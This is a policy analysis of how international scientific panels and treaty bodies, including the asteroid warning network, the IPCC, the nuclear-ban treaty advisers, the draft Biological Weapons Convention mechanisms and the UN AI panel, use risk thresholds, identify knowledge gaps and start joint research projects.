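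NASA's estimate of the probability peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, while the other two centres had 2.8% and 2.3%. Two days later it was below 1%, and on 24 February IAWN gave the all-clear, with the probability at 0.004%. The estimate changed because the measurements improved, not because the asteroid changed course. Astronomers begin with a long strip of places where the asteroid might be on a given date. If Earth lies inside a strip 100 Earth widths long and every position is equally likely, the chance of impact is about 1%. Better measurements might shorten the strip to 33 Earth widths, which raises the chance to about 3% if Earth is still inside. Once Earth lies outside the strip, the chance drops to almost nothing.

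At least 63 observatories and other facilities supplied more than 500 observations of asteroid 2024 YR4. As it faded, only larger telescopes could follow it. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how observers shared their schedules through IAWN, which let them avoid needless duplication without ever depending on a single telescope. The decisive measurements came in the second half of February, mostly from some of the largest ground-based telescopes. The James Webb Space Telescope later narrowed the estimated diameter from 40–90 metres to about 60.

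SMPAG considered whether to start planning missions, since the probability was above its threshold and the size probably was too. It decided on 31 January and again on 5 February that it was too early. The asteroid would stay visible until April or May, and waiting for better data would cause little delay. Borzych notes that the thresholds are guidance, so the group was free to wait. If the asteroid had faded from view with the risk unresolved, astronomers could not have observed it again until 2028.

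Staff at the Goldstone radar in California did not learn about the asteroid in time. Borzych reports that a radar observation in the first days would have been difficult to arrange over the holidays, but could have cut the estimated risk before any public warning. IAWN has since tested earlier alerts.

The rules also did not cover the Moon. After the danger to Earth had passed, astronomers' estimates of the chance of a lunar impact reached 4.3%. Such an impact could have endangered satellites, but neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office had instructions to monitor that risk. NASA (2026) ruled out the impact using Webb observations from February 2026, which indicated that the asteroid will pass 21,200 kilometres from the lunar surface.

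### What a threshold agreed in advance buys

The main benefit of a threshold is speed. IAWN sent its notice about two days after the three centres agreed, and no government had to be persuaded that 1.3% was worth a warning. A threshold also makes the decision fairer, because governments choose the number before they know whose territory is at risk. If they had set it in January 2025, countries under the asteroid's possible path might have wanted 0.5% and distant countries 5%. A threshold also limits false alarms, because IAWN had to announce the fall below 1% just as it had announced the rise.

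Comparing two months for the asteroid with eight years for CFC-11 overstates this benefit, because astronomers already had telescopes, staff and budgets, while the ozone scientists needed new stations in countries that had not yet agreed to host them. A threshold can start work quickly only if the necessary equipment and staff are already funded. Even SMPAG has little money of its own. Its *Summary of the 24th Meeting* (2025) records that funding for the coordinator of its legal working group ran out in August 2024.

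Thresholds work best when the first response does little harm if the alarm is false. If the calculations are accurate, about 99 of every 100 asteroids that just reach a 1% chance of impact will miss Earth. So many false alarms are acceptable when a warning leads to a few more nights of telescope time, but not when it starts an evacuation or bankrupts a company. The asteroid rules therefore require a higher probability before governments prepare on the ground.

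Such rules suit asteroids unusually well. Asteroids move according to well-known laws, the measurements are public, and separate teams can use them to calculate nearly the same probability of impact. Observing an asteroid does not change its behavior, and new observations usually settle whether it will hit Earth.

None of this holds reliably for AI or engineered disease. No equation gives the chance that a new AI system will cause a catastrophe, and experts who see the same test results can disagree greatly about it. The most useful data may be secret. People can also adapt to a threshold, for example by splitting a project into parts that each stay below it. A disease may cause serious harm within a few weeks of the first sign, which leaves little time for the estimates to converge.

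A treaty could use a measurable trigger instead of the probability. Several draft AI treaties do this with limits on computing power, but these become outdated unless someone keeps revising them, because developers learn to build equally capable systems with less computation. For disease, a better trigger may be an event, such as two independent laboratories finding signs of engineering in samples from the same outbreak.

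The parties could also set a threshold based on gaps in knowledge instead of danger. For example, a preliminary study could start automatically whenever measured emissions exceed reported ones by more than twice the stated uncertainty. In the CFC-11 case, the excess was 13,000 tonnes and the uncertainty 5,000, so this rule would have started a study of monitoring sites in 2018. A similar rule could apply when laboratory tests give conflicting answers. The parties would not need to agree on how likely a catastrophe is, and a small study is cheap enough to justify some false alarms.

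### Prompting others to fill the gaps

The biodiversity panel IPBES may encourage new research but may not carry it out. Its assessments list subjects on which evidence is missing, and its experts discuss these lists with scientific organisations and research funders. The panel has no research budget, so it depends on a funder to write the call for proposals and pay for the work.

A scientific panel's assessment can have some influence on which research gets funded. IPBES published an assessment of biodiversity scenarios and models in 2016, and in 2017 two networks of research funders, BiodivERsA and the Belmont Forum, opened a joint call on biodiversity scenarios. The funders were already interested in the subject, so it is hard to know how much of that research would have happened anyway.

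The external review of the platform's first work programme, which the members discussed in Paris in 2019, found that assessments had taken up most of the effort and that work on the other functions, including new knowledge, had lagged. This is unsurprising because a list of knowledge gaps, unlike an assessment, has no authors, no deadline and no meeting that must approve it. A panel could make joint projects more likely by choosing two or three gaps from each report and writing a costed proposal for each.

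### A specimen proposal

The proposal below is for the invented comparison of virus tests. Several of its fields follow the Multilateral Fund's rules for monitoring stations, under which applicants describe local skills, costs, access to data and other funding.

In this plan, each laboratory tests 90 natural samples over three years. If a laboratory mislabels 5% of natural viruses as engineered, its measured error rate will fall between about 0.5% and 9.5% roughly 95% of the time. That is too imprecise to rank good laboratories, but it is enough to identify one that mislabels 25%.

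| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Joint comparison of tests for engineered viruses |
| Finding | The panel reports that laboratories in earlier trials gave conflicting answers on 5 of 20 shared samples |
| Question | How often do national laboratories mistake a natural virus for an engineered one, or the reverse? |
| End product | A published test method with known error rates, which every party may use |
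| Lead state | State A, which appoints the project manager and provides the coordinating laboratory |
| Participants | Twelve states with one laboratory each, and any other party that joins at the start of a year |
| Work | Each laboratory tests 60 coded samples a year for three years, half natural and half engineered |
| Safety | Samples contain only non-infectious genetic material, and a biosafety officer from outside the project checks each batch |
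| Cost | $5.4 million: $2.9 million for laboratory work, $1.2 million for samples and shipping, $0.8 million for coordination and $0.5 million for review and publication |
| Who pays | Each of the twelve states pays $150,000 a year, and State A lends its premises free of charge |
| Approval | The twelve states sign an agreement and notify the conference of the parties |
| Data | The project publishes all results within six months, with a number in place of each laboratory's name |
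| Main risks | Customs delays, loss of trained staff, and a participant that withholds poor results |
| Stopping rule | The project ends early if fewer than eight laboratories return complete results in the first year |
| After three years | State A maintains the method for five years at its own expense |
| Return to the panel | Panel members who had no part in the project review the results within a year and state whether the gap remains |

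## What the IPCC shows

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for its 195 member governments. Bressler and Alstott, among others, have used it as a model for a panel on catastrophic risk. It runs almost no projects, but its reports have helped start several. Since 2024 its members have failed to agree on when to publish their next reports, and in late 2026 that dispute nearly stopped the IPCC from spending its own money.

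### How governments and scientists share the work

Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the IPCC in 1988, four years before governments adopted the climate convention. The IPCC is therefore separate from the treaty. The treaty's conference can invite it to write a report but cannot order one.

Member governments first agree on a report's outline. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the IPCC's bureau, made up of scientists elected by governments, chooses among them. The authors are volunteers and work from published research. *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton and Wilkins, 2026) explains that outside experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments then review the text once more. Finally, delegates must agree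 on each line of the summary for policymakers by consensus.

Government delegates can weaken or delete a sentence in a report's summary, but they cannot rewrite the chapter it came from, and the authors can refuse a change that contradicts their chapter. For example, the draft summary on cutting emissions included charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. Governments removed them in Berlin in 2014, but the charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

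The IPCC has completed six assessments, the first in 1990 and the latest in 2023. Its reports are supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so the panel may estimate what a carbon tax would do but may not recommend one.

### From gaps in the reports to joint research

The IPCC does not commission research, but others sometimes act on the gaps its reports identify. The 2007 report gave no upper limit for sea-level rise this century, because nobody understood well enough how fast the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica could slide into the sea. Two years later, the European Union began funding ice2sea, a project in which 24 institutions received about €10 million to study this question. The next IPCC report, in 2013, included an estimate for rapid changes in ice flow.

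Ice2sea was a cooperation project in the full sense, although the IPCC neither proposed nor funded it. Its organisers cited the IPCC's 2007 report as a reason for their work. That is decent evidence of a link, though researchers who want a grant have a motive to cite the IPCC, and glaciologists already knew about the problem. The project and the IPCC were also less separate than the formal rules suggest. David Vaughan, who led ice2sea, was one of the two scientists in charge of the 2013 report's chapter on observations of ice and snow.

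The record is stronger for emissions scenarios, the assumptions about future emissions that climate models need, because the joint work came after a dated IPCC decision and followed its terms. IPCC authors wrote the set of scenarios published in 2000. In 2006 the member governments decided that outside researchers should develop the next set and that the IPCC would only encourage them. The IPCC held an expert meeting in the Netherlands in 2007 to work out what the climate modellers needed. Four teams, based in the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Austria, then produced one pathway each, and modelling centres around the world used all four in the simulations behind the 2013 report.

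Those simulations were part of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, which the World Climate Research Programme has organised since 1995. Its method resembles the invented comparison of virus tests. Every centre runs the same experiments on its own climate model and publishes the results in a common format. In one experiment, carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, so it doubles after about 70 years. If one model warms by 1.5°C by then and another by 2.5°C, the difference must come from the models, because the carbon dioxide was the same. The centres mostly pay for their own computing.

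The IPCC did not create this project. The research programme dates from 1980, and modellers were already comparing atmospheric models before the IPCC finished its first report. The IPCC's influence is easier to see in the project's timing. Modellers have planned successive rounds so that the results would be ready for the next assessment, and for the seventh they chose a smaller "fast track" set of experiments to meet the deadline. Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026), an article on the climate news site, also mentions a workshop on tipping points and high-impact events that the IPCC and the research programme sponsored together in Paris in November 2025.

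There is much less evidence about the many smaller gaps that authors list at the ends of chapters. Nobody has the job of checking which gaps led to new research. People also remember Ice2sea and the scenarios because they worked, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often a gap stays open.

### The task force on inventories

The IPCC comes closest to running a project in its Task Force on National Greenhouse Gas Inventories. An inventory is a government's estimate of its country's emissions in a year. Governments rarely measure these emissions directly. They usually multiply the amount of an activity by an emission factor:

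emissions = activity × emission factor

Burning a tonne of ordinary hard coal releases about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a country that burns 1 million tonnes reports about 2.4 million tonnes of emissions. Two countries that burned the same amount of this coal but used different figures for emissions per tonne would report different totals, and neither could check the other's progress.

The task force develops a common method, provides software for the calculations and a database of emission factors, and has a permanent staff office in Japan. Its main guidelines date from 2006. The climate convention's science body had asked for a revision, experts from many countries wrote it, and in 2018 the parties to the Paris Agreement made the guidelines compulsory for all their inventories. A treaty on existential risk could follow the same steps to produce a shared test for engineered viruses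 or a common way of reporting laboratory accidents.

However, the task force draws on existing data and does not take measurements. If a government understates how much coal it burned, a better emission factor will not correct the error. In the CFC-11 case, the official production figures likewise looked accurate until scientists measured the air.

The task force has also kept working during the IPCC's worst disputes. At a meeting in Lima in October 2025, governments could not agree on when to publish the main assessment, but the IPCC (2025) announced that they had agreed on the content of a methodology report on removing and capturing carbon dioxide. Governments may find methods easier to agree on because methods do not single out any country and governments need them to complete their own reports.

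### The trust fund

The IPCC's trust fund depends on voluntary contributions, mostly from governments. The largest share pays for people from developing countries and former communist economies to attend meetings. The fund covers only part of the cost of an assessment, because employers pay for the authors' time and some governments host support staff.

According to preliminary figures from the IPCC (2026), the fund spent 6.9 million Swiss francs (CHF) in 2025 but received only CHF 3.8 million, so its balance fell from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million. Planned spending rises to CHF 8.8 million in 2026 and CHF 9.8 million in 2027. Both amounts are well above the $4.5 million a year that Bressler and Alstott budgeted for their panel.

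The secretariat calculated what would happen if contributions stayed at the 2025 level. The table gives its spending plans for 2026 to 2029 and the balances that follow from them, in millions of francs:

| Spending plan | Main changes | Total spending | Balance at end of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As budgeted | None, with all meetings in person | 32.9 | 3.7 | About 0 | 3.0 short |
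| Significant cuts | Most meetings online from 2027 | 26.2 | 6.8 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Severe cuts | All meetings online from 2027, and no translation of the new reports | 17.4 | 10.9 | 11.7 | 12.5 |

The secretariat wants to keep CHF 5 million in reserve so that it could close the IPCC in an orderly way. Only the severe cuts would protect that reserve until 2029. Contributions would have to rise by an average of 116% to keep the existing plans and a stable balance. The cuts would also affect the inventory task force, because the fund would halve its payments for the software and the database from 2027, or end them.

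The United States had long been one of the largest contributors. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from the IPCC and dozens of other international bodies. Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) described the budget that March as "under significant pressure" because of the withdrawal. But US policy cannot explain the whole deficit, because the fund was already spending more than it received in 2024, before Trump returned to office.

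Other governments have offered to fill part of the gap. At the Bangkok meeting in March 2026, South Korea promised to double its contribution and Sweden to raise its own by 150%. Jim Skea, the British scientist who chairs the IPCC, told Carbon Brief that other countries had also stepped in during Trump's first term, and that real difficulties would arise only if low contributions coincided with high spending. Both conditions largely held in 2025. In June 2026 the IPCC's deputy secretary, Ermira Fida, told delegates in Bonn that it had received only 19% of its approved budget for the year, the Pacific news service PINA reported. Some governments pay late in the year, so more money could still arrive, but the secretariat could not count on it because no government was obliged to pay.

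### The timetable of the seventh assessment

The seventh assessment will have three main reports, on the physical science of climate change, on its impacts and how to adapt, and on cutting emissions. In Istanbul in January 2024, governments failed to agree on when to publish them. They failed again in Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima and Bangkok. The Hangzhou meeting ended more than 30 hours late (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)*, 2025). When governments met in Addis Ababa in October 2026, Skea suspended the talks after five days without a decision (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026).

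Most of the argument is about the global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that takes place every five years. The next one ends at the climate summit in late 2028, known as COP33. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four timetables that were left on the table in Addis Ababa:

| Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions | Reports ready for COP33 |
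|---|---|---|---|
| May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
| April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |
| May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
| May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |

Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in 2028, as Basu (2026) explains in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*. They argue that the stocktake should use the latest science and that late reports would be less useful to governments. A Pacific climate envoy complained to Carbon Brief that a handful of countries were holding up science that islanders need to save lives. Critics of the fast schedule say it leaves poorer countries behind. According to the research institute Climate Analytics (2025), the majority responds that these countries need direct help to take part,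 which delay would not provide.

Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, China and Kenya are among those that want more time. They say small ministries cannot review several long reports in quick succession while preparing for climate negotiations. India argues that a rushed schedule would leave out scientists from developing countries, and that the IPCC serves wider purposes than one review. India also pointed out in Bangkok that no main report from the following assessment could be ready for the next stocktake in 2033, so matching the two schedules now would not solve the problem for long. Russia considers the risks of a slower schedule, such as outdated research and authors dropping out, to be minimal.

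Both sides have a case. The technical part of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so even under the fastest of the four timetables only one report would be ready for it, and the other two could inform only the final political stage. This weakens the argument for speed. But negotiators in Lima had already offered longer review periods with less overlap, and the opponents still refused. Saudi Arabia and Russia sell a lot of oil and gas and might prefer a stocktake with less evidence. That motive would not explain Kenya's position, though, and outsiders cannot be sure how much it matters to these governments.

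The fastest and slowest timetables differ by only nine months for the report on impacts and by at most ten months for the one on emissions. By the end of 2026, governments had been arguing about the timetables for almost three years.

### How the dispute reached the budget

The budget for an assessment depends on the timetable, because approving three reports in a year takes more meetings, travel and translation than approving one. A government that accepts a budget with three approval meetings in 2028 therefore comes close to accepting the fast timetable. Some countries objected to budget proposals for this reason, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December budget talks.

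The IPCC decides by consensus, so the objections were enough to block the budget. Under majority voting, the objectors would have lost one of the two arguments and the work would have continued. In Lima the chair avoided a blocked budget by asking governments to adopt one for 2026 only. Saudi Arabia warned in Bangkok that further delay over the timetable might leave the next budget unapproved, though it is unclear whether this was a prediction or a threat. In Addis Ababa governments agreed on neither the timetable nor the budget.

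The IPCC cannot spend money without a budget. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, explained that without one, the secretariat would have been unable to pay for daily work or in-person meetings with the money it already had. The IPCC's fund could have stopped paying for most of its activities on 1 January 2027, even though it held millions of francs.

Early on 4 December 2026, governments meeting again online agreed on a partial budget for 2027 but put off talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. Skea called the result a "severe compromise". The IPCC announced that work on all its planned reports could continue, but Robert Vautard, co-chair of the group on physical science, called the announcement "misleading" because the work would go on under very difficult conditions. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes the remark.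 Robert McSweeney, who wrote the article, had heard that the decision covers work only up to the Singapore meeting.

The online format also made it harder for some countries to take part. More than 30 African countries had warned the secretariat about unreliable electricity and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad said afterwards that fewer than ten African countries had managed to take part. The secretariat proposes to save money mainly by holding meetings online, so any cuts would fall heavily on the countries that most need the trust fund.

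A softer voting rule would not always have produced a decision. In Bangkok, where 106 member countries were present, the chair's team proposed a group to prepare a decision on the timetable. Templeton and Wilkins name 11 countries that could not support the proposal. If all 106 had voted, the 90% rule that Bressler and Alstott propose for their reports would have allowed ten objections, so the proposal would have failed by one vote. At least 18 countries opposed the next version, which would only have postponed the matter. That version would also have failed under the 90% rule, but it would have passed under a two-thirds rule if all the other countries had supported it.

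A simpler remedy is to let the previous year's budget continue automatically when governments cannot agree on a new one. A deadlock would then freeze the panel's plans without closing its office. This rule favours governments that prefer the current budget, and it raises no money, but it would have removed most of the danger in December 2026.

### What the separation from projects protects, and what it costs

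The deadlock over the IPCC's budget could not stop the model comparisons, because the IPCC does not run them. The modelling centres have their own funds and do not need the consent of 195 governments to start a simulation. If the IPCC's trust fund had paid for the computing, a quarrel about publication dates could have interrupted years of work. The IPCC's authors can also criticise a model more freely when the IPCC has not paid for it, although many of these authors work for the centres that build the models.

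The volunteers also gave the IPCC some protection, because they kept drafting the seventh assessment while governments argued. About 650 people attended the first joint meeting of lead authors in Paris in December 2025. But the volunteers could not continue indefinitely without dates or travel money. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that a group of them published an open letter about both problems in November 2026.

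The drawback of the separation is that the IPCC has to wait for others to act. The European Union had the money and scientists to study ice sheets, so a project was set up to fill that gap. A lack of weather stations in a poor country may appear in one assessment after another, because the people it harms cannot afford the stations and those who can have other priorities. This is a bigger problem for existential risks. Climate scientists publish tens of thousands of papers that a panel can review, while research on the worst pandemics or on a collapse of the food supply is sparse, and some of it is secret. A panel that only reviews published work might have little to say about the dangers that matter most.

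A treaty could keep most of the protection at a lower cost by letting the panel propose projects that other bodies pay for and carry out. The IPCC's work on scenarios came close to this arrangement.

### Whether climate action is a fair test

Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990, when the IPCC published its first report. A sceptic might conclude that decades of careful assessment achieved very little, and that a panel on existential risk would do no better.

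Emissions are a poor measure of the panel, because the IPCC has no power over them. They depend on energy prices, economic growth and the choices of governments that have read the reports. Nobody knows how high emissions would be if the IPCC had never existed. Governments adopted the climate convention two years after the first report, and the Paris Agreement a year after the fifth assessment. This timing does not prove that the reports caused the treaties, but the IPCC gave negotiators an account of the science that every government had accepted. Governments would also be unlikely to fight for three years over a publication date if they thought nobody would use the reports.

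A fairer test of a panel is how well it does its own job, which means whether governments accept its findings and use its methods, and whether anyone fills the gaps it names. The IPCC does well on the first two, but its record on gaps is mixed. The comparison with existential risk is still loose, because cutting emissions affects every economy, whereas many cooperation projects would cost a few million dollars and threaten no industry. The scientists who exposed the CFC-11 emissions got a quick response partly because the remedy was cheap. A project on AI or nuclear weapons might be as cheap and still meet fierce resistance, because it would involve military secrets.

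### The fear of politicising catastrophic risk

Some critics expect that an IPCC for catastrophic risks would turn scientific questions into diplomatic ones. The states with the most to hide would help edit the summary. Nuclear powers would negotiate the sentences on nuclear winter, and the countries with the leading AI companies would negotiate those on AI. Under a consensus rule, each could delete whatever it disliked. The public might then mistake a diplomatic compromise for the best scientific judgement, which could be worse than having no summary.

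The IPCC's recent meetings give this fear some support. In Bangkok, governments could not approve the minutes of their three previous meetings because they disagreed about whether to name the countries that had spoken. Near the end, Canada's delegation complained that it had heard "basically nothing" about the scientific work. Each side also accuses the other of bringing in politics. Saudi Arabia objected to a timetable "driven by the political priorities of a select group", and the Netherlands opposed rule changes that would make the reports less relevant to policy.

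Defenders of the IPCC reply that governments will dispute dangerous findings anyway, and that line-by-line approval makes them do so before publication and in front of the authors. A government that has accepted every sentence finds it harder to dismiss the report later. Independent experts can write more bluntly, but governments can ignore a report they had no part in. The full chapters also limit the harm done by delegates' cuts, because anyone can compare them with the summary and see what was removed, as happened with the charts in 2014.

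This reply is fairly convincing about the findings, since the authors control the chapters and can defend them. It is much less convincing about money and dates, where nothing comparable to the chapters constrains governments. The worst problems since 2024 have been over money and dates, even though delegates have continued to agree on outlines and methods. The founders of a new panel could keep line-by-line approval for the summary and still write a publication schedule and a minimum budget into the treaty, so that a government would have to get the treaty amended to delay a report.

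## The scientific panels on nuclear war, biological weapons and AI

Several newer bodies resemble a panel on existential risk more closely than the IPCC does. Two deal with nuclear war and one with AI. Governments have also negotiated a body for biological weapons, but the proposal was still a draft in late 2025. All four may point out missing research, but none has a clear power to start a joint project. The proposal on biological weapons comes closest, because it pairs a science body with a fund for cooperation.

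### The advisers to the nuclear ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), in force since January 2021, bans its members from developing, testing, possessing or using these weapons. *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* (Perera, 2026) lists 75 parties and another 26 signatories. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

The parties created a Scientific Advisory Group at their first meeting, in Vienna in 2022. Its 15 members serve as individuals, not as government delegates. They advise the parties on nuclear weapons, the effects of their use and ways to dismantle them, and their mandate includes building a network of scientific institutions. The group has no research budget. It writes working papers for the parties' meetings, and *Key Findings and Recommendations from the TPNW Scientific Advisory Group* (Mian and Kütt, 2025) summarises the paper for the March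 2025 meeting.

In 2023 the group recommended that the UN study the effects of nuclear war, which it had last done in 1988. Ireland and New Zealand, both parties to the treaty, took the idea to the General Assembly the following year, and the Assembly set up a panel to carry out the study. Other scientists and campaigners had also wanted a new study, so the group deserves only part of the credit. The case still shows how advisers without money or authority can start a project if a government is willing to sponsor their proposal.

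The treaty's first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Arete News reported in *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) that the conference ended with a political declaration and nine decisions, all by consensus. Perera writes that the parties made the Scientific Advisory Group permanent. The group still depends on governments to pay for any research it recommends.

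The parties also agreed on a voluntary mechanism for cooperation and assistance for victims of nuclear weapons use and testing, which nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026) lists among the main results. A UN database will match requests for help with offers. The 75 governments, though like-minded, found it harder to agree on financing and left the creation of an international trust fund to a new committee.

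A project on nuclear weapons would often need help from governments outside the treaty, because they hold the warheads and much of the relevant data. The declaration promises "dialogue with states both party and not party to the treaty", as Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). It also rejects nuclear deterrence as a fallacy, which may make that dialogue harder.

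The treaty creates a need for joint technical work. Under the text in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, the parties must designate an international authority to negotiate and verify the irreversible elimination of nuclear weapons programmes. Inspectors would have to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how to build one. The parties could test some methods on mock-ups, but only a nuclear-armed state could provide a real warhead.

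### The UN panel on the effects of nuclear war

The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the proposal from Ireland and New Zealand in November 2024 by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it, the United States abstained and China voted in favour. The full Assembly adopted it that December as resolution 79/238, which created the Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War.

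The UN Secretary-General appointed the 21 members of the panel on nuclear war in July 2025. They are studying the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war, locally and worldwide, from the first days to the following decades. The panel relies on the UN for funding and must report in 2027. *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes the panel's consultation with governments, scientists and international organisations in New York on 30 April 2026.

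The British government objected that everybody already knows nuclear war would be devastating. That is true of the blast, fire and radiation near a target, but scientists disagree about the effects on the climate. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, calculated that a war between India and Pakistan would send far less soot into the stratosphere than Alan Robock's group at Rutgers University had estimated. The amount matters for existential risk because soot at that height could block sunlight and ruin harvests in countries far from the fighting.

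Joint research could narrow this disagreement without access to secret war plans. Modelling centres in several countries could simulate the same fires in the same cities and compare the results, as climate modellers do in shared experiments. The panel may identify subjects for further research, so its report could recommend such a comparison, but other institutions would have to organise and fund it.

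NPT News Review's *The Security of All Peoples* (2026) argues that research on nuclear war should come from all over the world because such a war threatens everyone. Governments may also be more willing to accept an alarming result if their own scientists helped to produce it. Delegates at the 1955 Bandung Conference of Asian and African states had already proposed scientific collaboration on how nuclear tests affect people and the environment.

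### The drafts for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has about 190 parties but no inspectors and no permanent scientific body. At their Ninth Review Conference in 2022, the parties decided to develop two linked mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for cooperation and assistance. They gave the task to a working group that is open to all parties and decides by consensus. Its Brazilian chair, Frederico Meyer, set out both mechanisms in full in the *Draft final report of the Working Group* (BWC Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention, 2025), dated 1 October.

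The link between them is partly political. Many developing countries want better access to biotechnology, while many Western governments put more weight on scientific advice. A deal on both gives each side a reason to accept the part that interests it less.

#### Scientific advice

Under the draft, every party could nominate one expert to a Review Group, which would meet for four days a year and write a broad review of the year's topics. A Reporting Committee of 25 independent experts would use this review to write findings and recommendations. Both bodies would work by consensus but include minority views in their reports, so dissenters could record their disagreement instead of blocking the text.

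Governments would control the agenda. A review conference would choose broad themes by consensus, and the annual meeting of the parties could assign specific topics within those themes. The experts could propose topics, but the draft gives them no authority over policy.

The Reporting Committee could recommend a temporary working group of up to 15 people, including outside experts, for a question that needs deeper study. The group could start once it had enough money and the parties had completed a written silence procedure, in which a proposal passes if nobody objects by a deadline. This comes close to letting scientists start joint work, but the group would only study a topic and report on it, not run laboratory trials.

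#### Cooperation projects

The other mechanism would choose and fund projects. Any party or group of parties could apply with a plan setting out the project's aims, expected results, timetable and resources. A Steering Group of 20 states would write the selection criteria, check that nobody else was funding the same work and recommend a list of projects. A member whose country had applied would stay out of the discussion of that project. All the parties would then consider the list at their annual meeting.

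The parties could approve or reject the list as a whole. Suppose it has ten projects, each with an independent 5% chance of drawing a blocking objection. If the parties decided on each project separately, at least nine would pass about 91% of the time. As a package, all ten would pass about 60% of the time, and otherwise none would. But a government with a project on the list would have a reason not to object to the others. That could protect a useful but unpopular project, although it might also protect a useless one.

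A voluntary trust fund would pay for the projects. Each review conference would set a target for the fund and hold a pledging conference, but no party would have to contribute. Foundations and companies could also contribute. A foundation that gave at least 20% of the target, or a state or international organisation that gave at least 10%, could observe the Steering Group and speak at its meetings.

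As a guideline, the least developed countries and small island states would contribute 5% of the cost of a project they receive, and other countries 10%. Up to half of this contribution could be in kind. For a $200,000 project, one of the least developed countries would provide $10,000, of which up to $5,000 could be laboratory space or equipment. The draft only "encourages" these contributions, but the fund could not release any money until they arrived. The Steering Group could also consider a country's willingness to pay when choosing projects, which might put the poorest applicants at a disadvantage.

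The parties' assessed contributions would cover the main meetings of both mechanisms. The draft would also raise the convention's permanent staff from four to seven. The meetings and staff would therefore have fairly secure funding, while the projects would depend on donors.

#### From a finding to a project

Advisory scientists could not apply to the fund. The Steering Group would coordinate with them to look for discoveries that make new forms of cooperation possible, but a government would have to write the proposal. This avoids a conflict of interest for the scientists, but it leaves nobody responsible for turning their findings into plans.

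In the invented case of the virus tests, the process could take two years:

1. In December of the first year, the parties ask the scientists to study tests for engineered viruses.
2. The Review Group meets within 90 days, and the Reporting Committee holds two meetings later in the year.
3. In December of the second year, the parties receive the report, which recommends a comparison of laboratories.
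4. Twelve states apply together, and the Steering Group considers their proposal at least 30 days before the next annual meeting.
5. In December of the third year, the parties approve the package that contains the project.

This would be much faster than the search for new monitoring stations after the CFC-11 finding. States that applied before the scientists' final report could save up to a year.

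The comparison might not fit the fund very well, though. The fund is meant to promote the peaceful use of biology, with a focus on the needs of the countries that apply. Joint research on detecting outbreaks, including deliberate ones, qualifies. But to make a convincing case, twelve well-equipped laboratories would probably have to train colleagues in poorer countries.

The draft also contains looser forms of joint work. It recommends an international laboratory network for training, partnerships and advice on detection techniques. It also encourages parties to work with industry to test ways of verifying compliance, and to report the results to a new working group on verification. Both resemble opt-in projects, but the trials would have no budget and would depend on volunteers.

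#### The position of the negotiations

The draft was on the working group's agenda for 8–12 December 2025. The group's approval would have been only a recommendation, because neither mechanism can exist until a special conference or the Tenth Review Conference, due by 2027, adopts it. In October 2025, the draft still had blanks for the length of some members' terms and the timetable of the group on verification.

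The working group's mandate runs to the end of 2026, and a single government can hold up the whole package. The draft is therefore good evidence of what the chair thought governments might accept, but not of what they have agreed. Even if adopted, both mechanisms would have to be renewed at each review conference, about every five years, so a government that disliked the projects could try again to stop them.

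### The UN panel on AI

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI grew out of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement governments adopted in 2024. The General Assembly created the panel by resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. In February 2026 it approved the 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegation said the panel went beyond the UN's mandate.

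The AI panel publishes an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and shorter briefs on urgent subjects. It reviews existing research, covers only non-military uses of AI, and is not allowed to prescribe policy. The UN's digital office and other UN agencies provide its staff support. It has no mandate to fund research. The UN does not review or approve its findings.

#### The dispute over government influence

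Governments argued about how independent the panel should be. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in June 2026. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, and more say in nominating its members. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

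The case for a link is that governments are more likely to use findings on questions they helped to choose. A link would also give countries with few AI researchers some influence over a field that rich countries and their companies dominate. The case against a link is that governments could delay or weaken unwelcome findings, as they have at the IPCC. The richer countries largely got their way on the reports, which do not need government approval.

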